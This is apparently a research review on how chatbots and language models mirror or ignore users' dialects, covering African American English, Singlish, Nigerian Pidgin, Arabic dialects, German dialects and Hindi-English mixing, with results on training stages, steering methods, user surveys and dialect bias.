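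For British spelling, Singlish and Pidgin, the replies had too few places to count, so the team measured features per 100 words instead of density. Comparisons between varieties are therefore rough.

### How convergence falls during training

The table gives the ratios for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at each stage. All four versions received the requests in the same chat format.

| Stage | Informal SAE | British spelling | AAE | Singlish |
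|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.413 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| After training on checkable problems | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The pretrained model matched its users' informality fairly closely but matched little of their dialect. After SFT, it matched almost none of it. DPO then reduced convergence toward informal SAE in all ten models and toward British spelling in nine.

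The drop at SFT is harder to interpret than the drop at DPO. A pretrained model has not learned a chat format, and its behavior depends heavily on how researchers present the request. When the team presented the same requests as a transcript of a conversation, the pretrained OLMo-2 scored only 0.023 for informal SAE, lower than after SFT. The format stayed the same between SFT and DPO, so it can't explain the drop at DPO.

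After DPO, OLMo-2 still converged toward formal SAE, scoring 0.141 when users wrote formally. These users get somewhat more formal answers, but casual writers get almost the same answers as everyone else.

Testing with rule-generated requests may have understated how much the pretrained model could mirror a user's dialect. On real tweets in African American English (AAE), paired with human translations into Standard American English, the model scored 0.150 in the chat format. After DPO it scored 0.009, so the finished models hardly converged toward real AAE either.

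The models could still write AAE. When told to reply in it, three of them used AAE features at 41 to 59 percent of the rate in real AAE text, compared with 1 or 2 percent by default. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style and register raised OLMo-2's convergence ratio for AAE only from 0.001 to 0.003, so a user who wants AAE from such a model has to name the dialect.

Nobody seems to have deliberately taught these models to avoid AAE. The team's AAE and Singlish detectors flagged fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in the preference data it examined, and many of those were false alarms. When a prompt seemed to contain AAE, the preferred and rejected replies almost always had the same amount of it. Annotators can't favor or reject AAE if both replies are in SAE. The models probably learned a general chatbot style from thousands of SAE examples and applied it to everyone.

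### Five deployed chatbots

On October 2, 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of the requests, in every variety, to five commercial models, some of which are no longer their developers' newest.

| Model | Informal SAE | British spelling | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
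| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

All five models converged toward Nigerian Pidgin, but none converged noticeably toward AAE. Kimi's replies to Pidgin and SAE requests differed about half as much as the requests themselves. None of the finished open models scored above 0.061 for Pidgin.

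The study doesn't explain the difference. The chatbots may treat Pidgin as a separate language, since it has its own common words, such as "dey" and "wetin". Assistants normally answer French in French, and they might answer Pidgin in Pidgin for the same reason. An AAE request can look much closer to SAE, especially if it was generated by rules. The AAE request about the sister differs from the SAE version in only three places, and a chatbot could easily treat those differences as irrelevant. The team didn't test the commercial models on AAE written by people, which would help to settle this.

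### British spelling and AAE grammar

Two models that both answer in SAE may still have learned different things, so Kou and colleagues also looked at what each round of training changed inside the models. They took a model's SAE reply and made a copy that differed only in dialect features. They then measured how much DPO had changed the probability of each version, using the logarithm of the probability per token:

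matching bonus = (change for dialect reply − change for SAE reply, after a dialect request) − (the same difference after the SAE twin)

Suppose that after a request in AAE, DPO lowers the likelihood of the AAE reply by 0.05 and of the SAE reply by 0.01, a difference of −0.04. After the same request in SAE, it lowers them by 0.03 and 0.01, a difference of −0.02. The matching bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.02. Training has made the AAE reply less likely for both users, with a larger drop for the user who wrote in AAE.

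The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten models. Nine models showed no clear penalty for British and Australian spelling. After adjusting for reply length and each reply's likelihood before DPO, the team found that training favored matching these spellings over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten models, by an average of 0.020 per token.

That result depends partly on the analysis. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite pattern. The team also added this comparison after registering their plans. In the analysis they had planned, the effect was in the same direction in nine models but clearly above zero in only two.

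The comparison sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so it can't show whether the models learned to favor prestigious varieties over stigmatized ones. "Colour" and "color" are the same word, both spellings are standard, and replacing one with the other leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Replacing "he hasn't said anything" with "he ain't said nothing" changes two words and makes the sentence less like the helpful prose that developers train on. A model could penalize the second change more for that reason, without having learned anything about prestige.

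The team acknowledges this and offers one partial check. Singlish particles such as "lah" are words, so they involve no unusual grammar, and in seven models they produced the opposite result from British spelling. Unlike spelling, though, a particle changes a sentence's tone. A fairer test would compare British spelling with a respelling that has no prestige, such as "nite" for "night". Prestige also doesn't explain the commercial chatbots' behavior well, since three of the five converged more toward Pidgin, which is stigmatized, than toward British spelling.

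### Training against too little dialect and too much

The team tried to make the smallest OLMo-2 model, which has 1 billion parameters, mirror its users by training it on pairs in which the dialect reply was always preferred. They added these pairs to 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 did not change convergence on features left out of the training. Adding 60,000, a third of all the data, increased convergence, but the model also began using dialect with people who had written in SAE.

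To prevent this, the team designed calibrated accommodation pairs. They start with the model's own SAE reply and make two more versions, one with about as much dialect as the user's message and one with dialect in every sentence. These invented replies to the tenant show the difference:

- **Standard:** "Write to the landlord, and don't leave anything out. If he isn't answering, call the city. You don't have to pay anyone for the repair."
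- **Matched:** "Write to the landlord, and don't leave anything out. If he ain't answering, call the city. You don't have to pay anyone for the repair."
- **Overdone:** "Write to the landlord, and don't leave nothing out. If he ain't answering, call the city. You don't have to pay nobody for the repair."

Every sentence in the overdone version is possible AAE. It is overdone only for a user who writes with less dialect than that. The training data then contains three kinds of pair:

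| What the pair penalizes | User's request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little dialect | Dialect | Matched | Standard |
| Too much dialect | Dialect | Matched | Overdone |
| Dialect imposed on an SAE user | SAE | Standard | Overdone |

Half of the added pairs were of the first kind, and a quarter were of each of the other two. The team trained the model on some features of AAE and Singlish and kept others for the test, so it couldn't score well just by memorizing a few words. A control model got the same number of added pairs, all in SAE.

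| Result on new requests | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio, features left out of training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect in AAE replies, as a multiple of the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect in Singlish replies, as a multiple of the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words when the user asks for SAE | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

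Calibrated pairs raised convergence by 0.173 compared with the control, and one-sided pairs raised it by 0.043. For SAE users, calibrated pairs added 0.001 dialect features per 100 words and one-sided pairs added 0.560.

Part of the gap in convergence came from a formatting problem in the older program the team had used to make the one-sided pairs. When the team remade them with the newer program, one-sided pairs raised convergence by 0.201, slightly more than calibrated pairs did. The main advantage of calibrated pairs is that they keep the model from overusing dialect. After training on the remade one-sided pairs, the model's replies used Singlish at more than ten times the user's rate, and SAE users got 0.378 extra dialect features per 100 words.

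Before training, the team had set five criteria for success. The model passed two, by converging enough and by following instructions as well as the control did. It failed the other three:

- **Matching the user's amount of dialect.** Its AAE replies had about a sixth of the user's density, no better than with one-sided pairs. The Singlish replies looked better, but the one-sided results varied too much between training runs to be sure.
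- **Adjusting when the user's amount changes.** Its replies contained more Singlish when the request did, but the increase was much smaller than with one-sided pairs. This failure means less than the others, because the one-sided model got its steep increase by overshooting.
- **Writing SAE on request.** After "Please answer in Standard English," it still used 0.68 dialect features per 100 words.

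The last failure would bother users most, because many AAE speakers want SAE from an assistant at least some of the time. A model that keeps saying "ain't" after they have asked it to stop is worse than one that never used AAE. A 1-billion-parameter model follows instructions poorly in general, so a larger one might do better.

The shortage of AAE probably came from the training data. Many replies had too few sentences that the program could alter, and only 39 percent of the "matched" replies came within a quarter of the user's dialect density. In a run the team describes as exploratory, they aimed for one and a half times the user's density instead, and convergence doubled with no added dialect for SAE users.

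Each kind of pair was necessary. Without the pairs that penalize too much dialect, convergence rose to 0.583 above the control, but the model used more than seven dialect features per 100 words after a request for SAE. Without the pairs that protect SAE users, the model barely converged. This is surprising because those pairs reward SAE, but they may teach the model that the right reply depends on who is writing. Supervised fine-tuning on the matched replies had no effect on convergence.

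The method worked much less well on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from another developer. Calibrated pairs raised convergence by only 0.017, below the team's preset minimum of 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. The team also trained this model differently, updating only a small set of added weights. Calibrated pairs have therefore shown promise on only one very small model. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to decide whether a model should reply in their variety, and the study didn't ask any speakers to rate the replies as users.

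### Rewarding dialect features directly

Another approach is to score each reply for dialect and train the model to raise that score. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiaLLM* for Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They first trained the models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. Then they fine-tuned a separate version for each variety on replies that Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program, had converted.

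For the last stage they compared three methods. DPO learned from pairs in which the converted reply beat the SAE original. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, have the model write four replies to each prompt and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO adjusts the model token by token, while GSPO treats each reply as a unit. Both used this reward:

reward = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × first meaning score + 0.1 × second meaning score

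The meaning scores compare the reply with a reference answer, and the team put all three scores on a common scale before adding them. The dialect score comes from a classifier that estimates, for each feature on a list, the probability that the reply contains it:

dialect score = log(1 + sum of the probabilities)

If the classifier detects three features in a reply with certainty, the score is log 4, or 1.39. With seven features it is log 8, or 2.08. Each extra feature raises the score, though by less than the one before. The score doesn't depend on the user's message, so unlike calibrated pairs, this reward doesn't penalize a reply for using more dialect than the user.

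GRPO raised the dialect score the most in all three models. To check whether the replies really contained more dialect, Painter and colleagues counted dialect features with a second program that didn't use the classifier. The table gives both results for two of the models, averaged over the three varieties.

| Method | Llama, dialect score | Llama, features per 1,000 tokens | Qwen, dialect score | Qwen, features per 1,000 tokens |
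|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 2.34 |
| DPO | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 2.32 |
| GRPO | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| GSPO | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

By the second count, GRPO's replies had the least dialect. In Gemma, GSPO's replies had the least, followed by GRPO's. The counts come from only 25 prompts per variety, and the second program misses many features, but the score and the count clearly did not rise together.

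Native or near-native speakers then picked the most dialectal of three replies from the Llama versions. They chose the DPO version's reply most often for Indian and Northern British English, and the GSPO version's most often for Australian English. This is weak evidence because each variety had only two annotators, and the two for Indian English picked the same reply just 12 percent of the time. Random choices would match about a third of the time.

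The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that the reward measured the wrong thing. Its features come from a linguistic atlas, which records which features occur in a variety but not which ones make speech recognizable. Some occur in several varieties, so a reply can contain many of them without sounding as if it came from anywhere in particular. The classifier was also trained on Multi-VALUE's output, so a model that scores well on it may only be reproducing patterns specific to that program, which a listener wouldn't notice or would find odd. One Northern British reply contains the phrase "align with me core values", which puts a dialect pronoun in corporate prose.

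Ordinary fine-tuning on converted replies did more to make the model's answers dialectal than any reward did. Excluding ties, annotators judged the fine-tuned Llama more dialectal than the usual chat version in 84 percent of comparisons for Indian English and 87 percent for Northern British English, but only 48 percent for Australian English. They had no consistent preference between fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning plus GRPO.

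They were judging how dialectal a reply sounded, not whether they would want an assistant to write it. Each of these models also writes in its own variety no matter who is asking, so a developer would still need a switch or a way to detect the user's dialect to choose between them.

### Steering a model toward AAE without retraining

A developer can also change a model's dialect while it is running. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this technique, called activation steering, on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

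As a model reads a text, each layer turns the words into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers fed each model 7,000 pairs of openings from tweets, one in AAE and one in SAE, and recorded the activations at the last word. For each layer, they subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE activations and averaged the differences over all the pairs to get a direction from SAE toward AAE.

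Next they looked for the layers where a push would help most. They scrambled the model's input at the AAE words and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer made the model favor an AAE continuation more strongly, that layer mattered. They chose the four that mattered most and, at every token, changed the activations like this:

new activations = old activations + strength × layer weight × AAE direction

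The four weights add up to 1, and more important layers get larger weights. A single strength setting applies to the whole model, so a developer can raise it, lower it, or set it to zero to restore the original model.

In the main test, each model read the beginning of an AAE tweet and chose between an AAE ending and an SAE ending. The table gives the percentage of times it chose the AAE ending. For prompting, the researchers showed the model four solved examples. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

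| Model | Unchanged | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering added 18 to 24 points, about twice as much as fine-tuning did. The steered models still chose the SAE ending for an AAE tweet between a third and half of the time.

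The percentages are not very reliable. The unchanged Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4 percent of the time on the larger collection of tweets, compared with 42.9 percent here, a difference as large as the gain from steering. The researchers found that scores in this test depend a good deal on where they cut the tweet in two, because the wrong ending may repeat or skip a word at the join. The comparison between methods is more reliable than any single figure because all the methods in the table were tested on the same tweets with the same cuts.

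The side effects on SAE were mostly small. After an SAE opening, the steered models chose the SAE ending at most 3 points less often than before. Measured by perplexity, five of the six models became less than 5 percent worse at predicting SAE text, but Phi-3 became 19 percent worse. Scores on short tests of general knowledge and math rose or fell by at most 2.5 points, which could be chance.

For these results, the researchers used steering strengths chosen to avoid damaging the model. At the highest strength they tried, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending for SAE openings only 68 percent of the time, down from 89 percent. A developer who raised the strength to please AAE users could make the model worse for other users unless the steering switched off for them.

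Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared steered and unsteered text from the models, without knowing which was which. On average, they thought the steered text matched the dialect better in 73.0 percent of cases and the unsteered text in 9.8 percent. They called the steered text exaggerated 5.1 percent of the time and the unsteered text 35.2 percent. So the unsteered models sometimes exaggerated AAE, even though they preferred SAE when given a choice, and steering them toward AAE seems to have made their AAE more natural.

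All of this concerns completing tweets, where the model writes as the person who began the tweet. An assistant speaks as itself in a conversation, so steering might make it seem to be impersonating the user. But the strength of the steering is adjustable, so one model could serve both settings of the switch that many Black Americans said they would like.

### Training for understanding

A user who is happy with replies in SAE instead needs a model trained to understand AAE as well as it understands SAE. Most early work on dialect had this aim. Researchers used adapters, small modules that they add to a finished model and train while leaving the rest unchanged.

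*TADA* (2023) trained an adapter to make the model's internal representation of a dialect sentence resemble that of its SAE counterpart. If it worked perfectly, "my heat be going out" and "my heat keeps going out" would have the same internal representation, so the model could answer either one in its usual way. Developers can combine the adapter with others trained for particular tasks, so they don't need dialect examples for every task. *DADA* (2023) used nearly 200 adapters for individual features of grammar. The system combines the adapters for the features in each sentence, which suits dialects that share features and speakers who use only some of a dialect's features.

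Both approaches need dialect text for training. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) tried to avoid this requirement for new dialects. It trained a second network to generate an adapter for each dialect from a description of its grammar, drawn from linguists' records.

These adapters made models more accurate on dialect versions of standard language tests, but *TADA* calls for further work to reduce the remaining gap. The models were much smaller than today's assistants, and the methods focused on grammar. Since human rewrites of reasoning problems usually caused more errors than rule-based ones, an adapter that handles only grammar would solve only part of the problem.

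A more direct approach is to add dialect to the training data. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B on about 365,000 examples built from their dialect conversations. Accuracy on their own test rose from 30 percent to about 90 percent, higher than the strongest commercial models scored. With only a tenth of the data, Qwen still reached 93 percent on one task. But the test consists of identifying dialects and completing replies in them, and the training examples were produced in the same format by the same process. A model trained this way could learn to distinguish Scottish English from Irish English and still misunderstand a Scottish user's question about a boiler.

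Steering may have improved the models' understanding. The six models labeled the sentiment of an AAE tweet and its SAE translation the same way 51 to 80 percent of the time before steering and 63 to 86 percent afterward. But the researchers didn't measure accuracy, and two matching labels can both be wrong.

Painter and colleagues measured accuracy in both dialects using GLUE, a collection of language comprehension tests in SAE, and the AAE version that Ziems and colleagues had made by applying rules to the original. The table compares the original models with versions trained on the international corpus and then on ordinary example replies, with no particular dialect as a target.

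| Model | SAE before | AAE before | Gap before | SAE after | AAE after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 | 64.0 | 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 7.1 |

The gap between SAE and AAE scores shrank in all three models and disappeared in Qwen. But all three scored lower in SAE, and Gemma also scored much lower in AAE. Llama's gap narrowed almost entirely because its SAE score fell. Only the change in Qwen would have helped AAE speakers.

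Even Qwen's improvement may have little to do with dialect. Its AAE score fell to 50.3 after training on the international corpus, and rose only after fine-tuning on the ordinary example replies. The team didn't fine-tune a version of Qwen on those replies alone, so we can't tell whether the corpus helped. The later stages, including DPO and GRPO, barely changed Qwen's scores in either dialect.

Zhou and colleagues got a better result from GPT-4 with a longer prompt and no training. The closest training equivalent would be to train a model on requests written by AAE speakers, paired with the best available SAE answers, and test it on matched pairs it had never seen. If Yang is right that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of training, some of it might remain, but the model would at least be learning to understand the tenant without learning to imitate them.

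## Arabic, German dialects and mixed Hindi-English

A model that understands African American English (AAE) and answers in Standard American English (SAE) would suit many AAE speakers, who are used to reading SAE from software. Standard varieties have different roles in other communities. Arabic speakers learn Standard Arabic after their home dialect, German-speaking Swiss use Standard German mostly for writing, and many Indians switch between Hindi and English mid-sentence.

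### Arabic, where nobody grows up speaking the standard

Arabic is a well-known case of diglossia, in which a community uses one variety for writing and formal occasions and another for everyday conversation. The formal variety, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), has no native speakers (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024, *AL-QASIDA*). Arabic speakers grow up with a local dialect and learn MSA later. The varieties can differ greatly. "I want" is roughly "urid" in MSA, "ayez" in Egyptian Arabic and "biddi" in Jordanian Arabic, and a whole sentence may have no words in common across the three.

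An MSA reply to a casual message can therefore sound stiff even to someone who reads MSA easily, and people with little schooling may struggle to read it. An Egyptian who has trouble reading MSA may be unable to follow good advice written in it, whereas an AAE speaker can normally use good advice written in SAE.

Robinson and colleagues gave nine models requests in eight dialects, from Morocco to Kuwait, and used two classifiers to score the replies:

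dialect score = P(reply is in dialect) × P(reply is in the variety of the user's country)

If the classifiers give a reply 0.8 and 0.5, it scores 0.4. A reply in pure MSA scores close to zero, however good it is. Almost all the models scored below 0.5, mostly because they answered in MSA rather than in the wrong dialect. The scoring is a little harsh, since many sentences are normal in several neighboring countries and the classifier splits its probability among them.

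Three speakers of Egyptian or Syrian Arabic rated replies from GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+. The models had generally understood the requests, and the raters found the replies fluent and responsive but mostly not in the right dialect. The more dialectal replies were not significantly less fluent, so the models could apparently write in dialect but seldom did. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

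As with AAE, the later stages of training may be partly responsible. Without that training, Command R+ kept to the user's dialect more, though it followed requests poorly and tended to repeat them. But the finished Llama 3.1 kept to the dialect about as well as its pretrained version, so a model can go through those stages without losing this ability. Putting five example exchanges in the prompt raised Command R+'s dialect scores on every kind of text tested.

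More recent work describes the same pattern. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which the Saudi model ALLaM 34B consistently answered Egyptian and Hijazi prompts in the style of MSA. In August 2026, researchers in Abu Dhabi released a test covering 13 dialects. They also found a gap between what models understand and what they can produce, according to Emarat Al Youm's *من الإمارات.. أول معيار لاختبار فهم الذكاء الاصطناعي لـ 13 لهجة عربية* (2026).

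### Steering and selling Arabic dialects

Elozeiri and colleagues tried to close this gap with activation steering, which other researchers had used to move models toward AAE. They steered only the first 30 tokens of each reply from two small Arabic models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B. Two annotators per dialect then scored replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. In the table, quality is the average of fluency, coherence and authenticity, and a high formality score means the reply reads like MSA.

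| Model and dialect | Quality before | Quality after | Formality before | Formality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 3.70 | 4.23 | 3.20 | 1.80 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 3.30 | 3.63 | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 3.51 | 3.86 | 4.95 | 2.39 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 3.01 | 2.66 | 4.34 | 2.71 |

Quality also rose for both models in Syrian Arabic and for ALLaM in Saudi Arabic. Fanar's Moroccan replies became more authentic but less fluent and less coherent. A language model that scored the same qualities did not detect these declines. Its average score for those replies rose from 2.94 to 4.06, so a developer who relied on it would have released worse Moroccan Arabic.

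Steering may not be necessary. When Elozeiri and colleagues told ALLaM to answer in Egyptian, its dialect score rose from 0.31 to 0.63, while steering raised it to 0.51. Fanar's score rose from 0.02 to 0.38 with either method. The annotators didn't rate the replies produced by instruction, so this comparison relies on automatic scores. They also weren't asked whether they would want an assistant to write in dialect.

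Companies and research institutes already offer AI models that support Arabic dialects. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports the October 2026 launch of Jais 3, an Emirati model designed to master Arabic dialects. Karnak Chat, an Egyptian assistant, began a pilot in August with a model for both MSA and Egyptian Arabic, according to CairoScene's *Karnak Chat Pilot Introduces Egyptian-Built Arabic AI Assistant* (2026). Another model, Arcee-Meraj, covers Egyptian, Levantine, Maghrebi and Gulf Arabic. There seems to be no published study of how users react to these products. The linguistic case for answering Arabic speakers in dialect is strong, but it still lacks the kind of evidence that exists for AAE.

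### What German dialect speakers want

In a survey of German dialect speakers, more wanted software to understand their dialect than to answer in it. For *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked 327 people in the fall of 2023 how useful they would find various tools for their own dialect. Most participants were in Germany, with smaller groups in Switzerland and Austria.

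| Tool | Find it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into written Standard German | 61% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for the dialect | 25% |

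Some participants worried that software would get their dialect wrong. Fifty-nine percent opposed spellcheckers, which would correct their writing toward a standard form of the dialect, not toward Standard German. Several people said that they spell words to match local pronunciation and wouldn't want a program to change their spellings. Nearly two-thirds opposed having a standard spelling at all. An assistant could therefore annoy a Bavarian speaker by correcting their Bavarian, even if it had no bias toward Standard German.

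The survey probably overstates the demand for replies in dialect. It reached participants through dialect societies and social media, and about a third of them were active in preserving their dialect. This group was more favorable to chatbots and voice assistants that write in dialect. Participants were also judging whether a tool would be useful, and someone may call a tool useful because it would help the dialect survive, without planning to use it.

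Attitudes also differed by region. In Switzerland, where dialect has high prestige and people often reserve Standard German for writing, 87 percent wanted voice assistants that understand dialect. Speakers of Low German, a declining regional language of northern Germany, were more favorable than other Germans and Austrians to chatbots that answer in it, and to spellcheckers. Several people have proposed spelling systems for Low German that a spellchecker could use. A single policy for "German dialects" would not suit either group very well.

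### When a model knows that someone speaks dialect

A model can understand a dialect and still be biased against its speakers. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on seven varieties: Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian, Saterland Frisian, Ripuarian and Rhine Franconian. They paired 50 Wikipedia passages in each variety with Standard German translations corrected by a native speaker.

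Each prompt described two writers. In one version, the model saw a dialect passage and its Standard German translation. In the other, it saw only labels, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The model then had to assign adjectives to the writers. These covered six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. The bias score was:

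bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

Suppose a model gives the dialect writer four adjectives such as "illiterate" and one such as "scholarly", and does the reverse for the standard writer. Its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Random assignment would average 0. GPT-5 Mini got the maximum score of 1.0 for "uneducated" when given the passages.

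The models also decided such things as which writer to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers. On this test, a score of 0 means an even split, and 1 means that every decision fit the stereotype. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 for "uneducated" when it saw only labels, so about 96 percent of its decisions followed the stereotype. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions followed that stereotype too, but in most of the significant results on the adjective test, the models gave the dialect writer the unfriendly words.

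Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it, as in some of the AAE tests. In the decision test, the two versions differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced the higher score in 88 percent of those. Bui and colleagues suggest that safety training has focused on racism and sexism and overlooked dialect. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

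The test was designed to bring out stereotypes, so its scores don't predict how often a chatbot would insult a Bavarian user. The model had to divide the adjectives between two people. Comparing writers side by side also increased bias against AAE. When the model was given only a label, it could base its choice only on the stereotype. But poor spelling doesn't explain the results. When Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passage with Standard German and garbled about half the words, the models showed less bias on every trait except friendliness.

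These findings create a problem for the dialect switch that many Black Americans said they would like. A setting such as "reply in Bavarian" names the user's dialect, as does a note in the assistant's memory. Bui and colleagues didn't test whether naming the dialect this way makes an assistant's advice worse, but a developer who adds such a setting should compare the advice with the setting on and off.

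### Chatbots that mix Hindi and English

Many Indians mix Hindi and English in one conversation or one sentence, which is called code-mixing or code-switching. The result, Hinglish, is not a dialect of either language, but it also raises the question of whether an assistant should write the way its user does. The best-known study of this question for Hinglish found more enthusiasm for the idea than any of the AAE studies did.

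In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020), 91 people from India chatted with an English-only bot for up to 15 minutes and then with one that mixed in Hindi. Software couldn't yet mix the languages reliably, so three linguists secretly sat between the users and an ordinary English chatbot, translating messages and adding Hindi to the replies. On seven-point scales, the mixing bots averaged 5.28 for conversational ability and 5.24 for human-likeness, compared with 4.46 and 4.39 for the English bot. In written comments, 53 percent of participants indicated that the mixing had improved their opinion of the bot, and 13 percent indicated that it had lowered their opinion. Some of the participants who disliked the mixing found it too informal or thought there was too much Hindi.

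Everyone used the English bot first, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or novelty. The researchers chose this order because they thought that using a Hinglish bot first would change how people judged an English one. A third group that used the English bot twice would have shown how much ratings rise without any Hindi.

Half of the participants got a bot that mixed languages in every message, whatever they wrote. The other half got one that adjusted to them. This "nudge" bot measured each message on a scale from 0 (all English) to 7 (all Hindi). It began in English, added a little Hindi, and watched for a response. If the user's next message was at least two levels below the bot's last one, the bot backed off to one level below the user. It also backed off if the user's last two messages together contained less Hindi than its own. Otherwise it chose:

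next level = average of the last three messages, rounded down, + a random number from 0 to 3

Suppose the bot has just written at level 3. If the user answers at level 1, the bot goes back to plain English. If the user's previous message was at level 1 and the user now answers at level 3, the average rounds down to 2, and the bot's next message will be between levels 2 and 5.

Among the 64 people who mixed languages themselves, the bot that always mixed scored 5.5 for human-likeness and the nudge bot scored 5.38. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) reports that Bawa's participants preferred bots that mimicked their own mixing, but these ratings offer little support for that. People who thought their bot was following their lead were more likely to find its Hindi natural, but they may have thought it was following them because they already liked it. The ratings are good evidence for using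 some Hindi, but much weaker evidence for matching each user closely. Bawa and colleagues still recommend nudging when a developer doesn't know the user, because the nudge bot's ratings varied slightly less.

### Mixing well

Unlike the linguists in that study, models often fail to write good Hinglish. People mostly type casual Hinglish in Latin letters, but annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) noted that many models insert words in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Models also have trouble with word choice. A Hinglish speaker can use a Hindi verb or combine an English verb with "karna" ("to do"). Both are grammatical, but speakers prefer one or the other depending on the verb. In *Do LLMs model human linguistic variation?*, Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues found that current models don't reliably match those preferences.

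In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed it when the bot switched languages predictably. When it switched at random or used phrases bilinguals don't say, such as "la fork", people enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

Some multilingual communities rarely mix languages within a sentence. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba talk to a chatbot. Most people there know Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students changed languages between messages but rarely within one. They wrote mostly in English, but the share of messages in Spanish or the creole rose from 15 percent when they discussed university life to 24 percent when they discussed local food and culture. A chatbot that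 blended all four languages in its replies would not have matched the way these students wrote.

Users who mix languages may get fewer accurate answers than those who write in English. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) asked three small open models matched factual questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish. All three made up substantially more false answers in Hindi and Hinglish than in English.

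### What should vary between communities

The differences from AAE are easiest to see side by side.

| | Stigma | Writing | Does a standard reply feel neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | Strong, with consequences for housing and work | SAE spelling; respelled words can look like parody | To many users, yes |
| Arabic dialects | Everyone has a dialect, but fluent MSA suggests education | Common online; MSA for formal texts | Probably not in casual chat, though nobody has tested it with users |
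| German dialects | High prestige in Switzerland; lower pay for speakers in Germany | No agreed spelling for most; common in text messages | Probably in writing, less so in speech |
| Hindi-English | Some people consider mixing too informal | Usually Latin letters, with no fixed spelling | English is normal for software, but users rated mixing higher |

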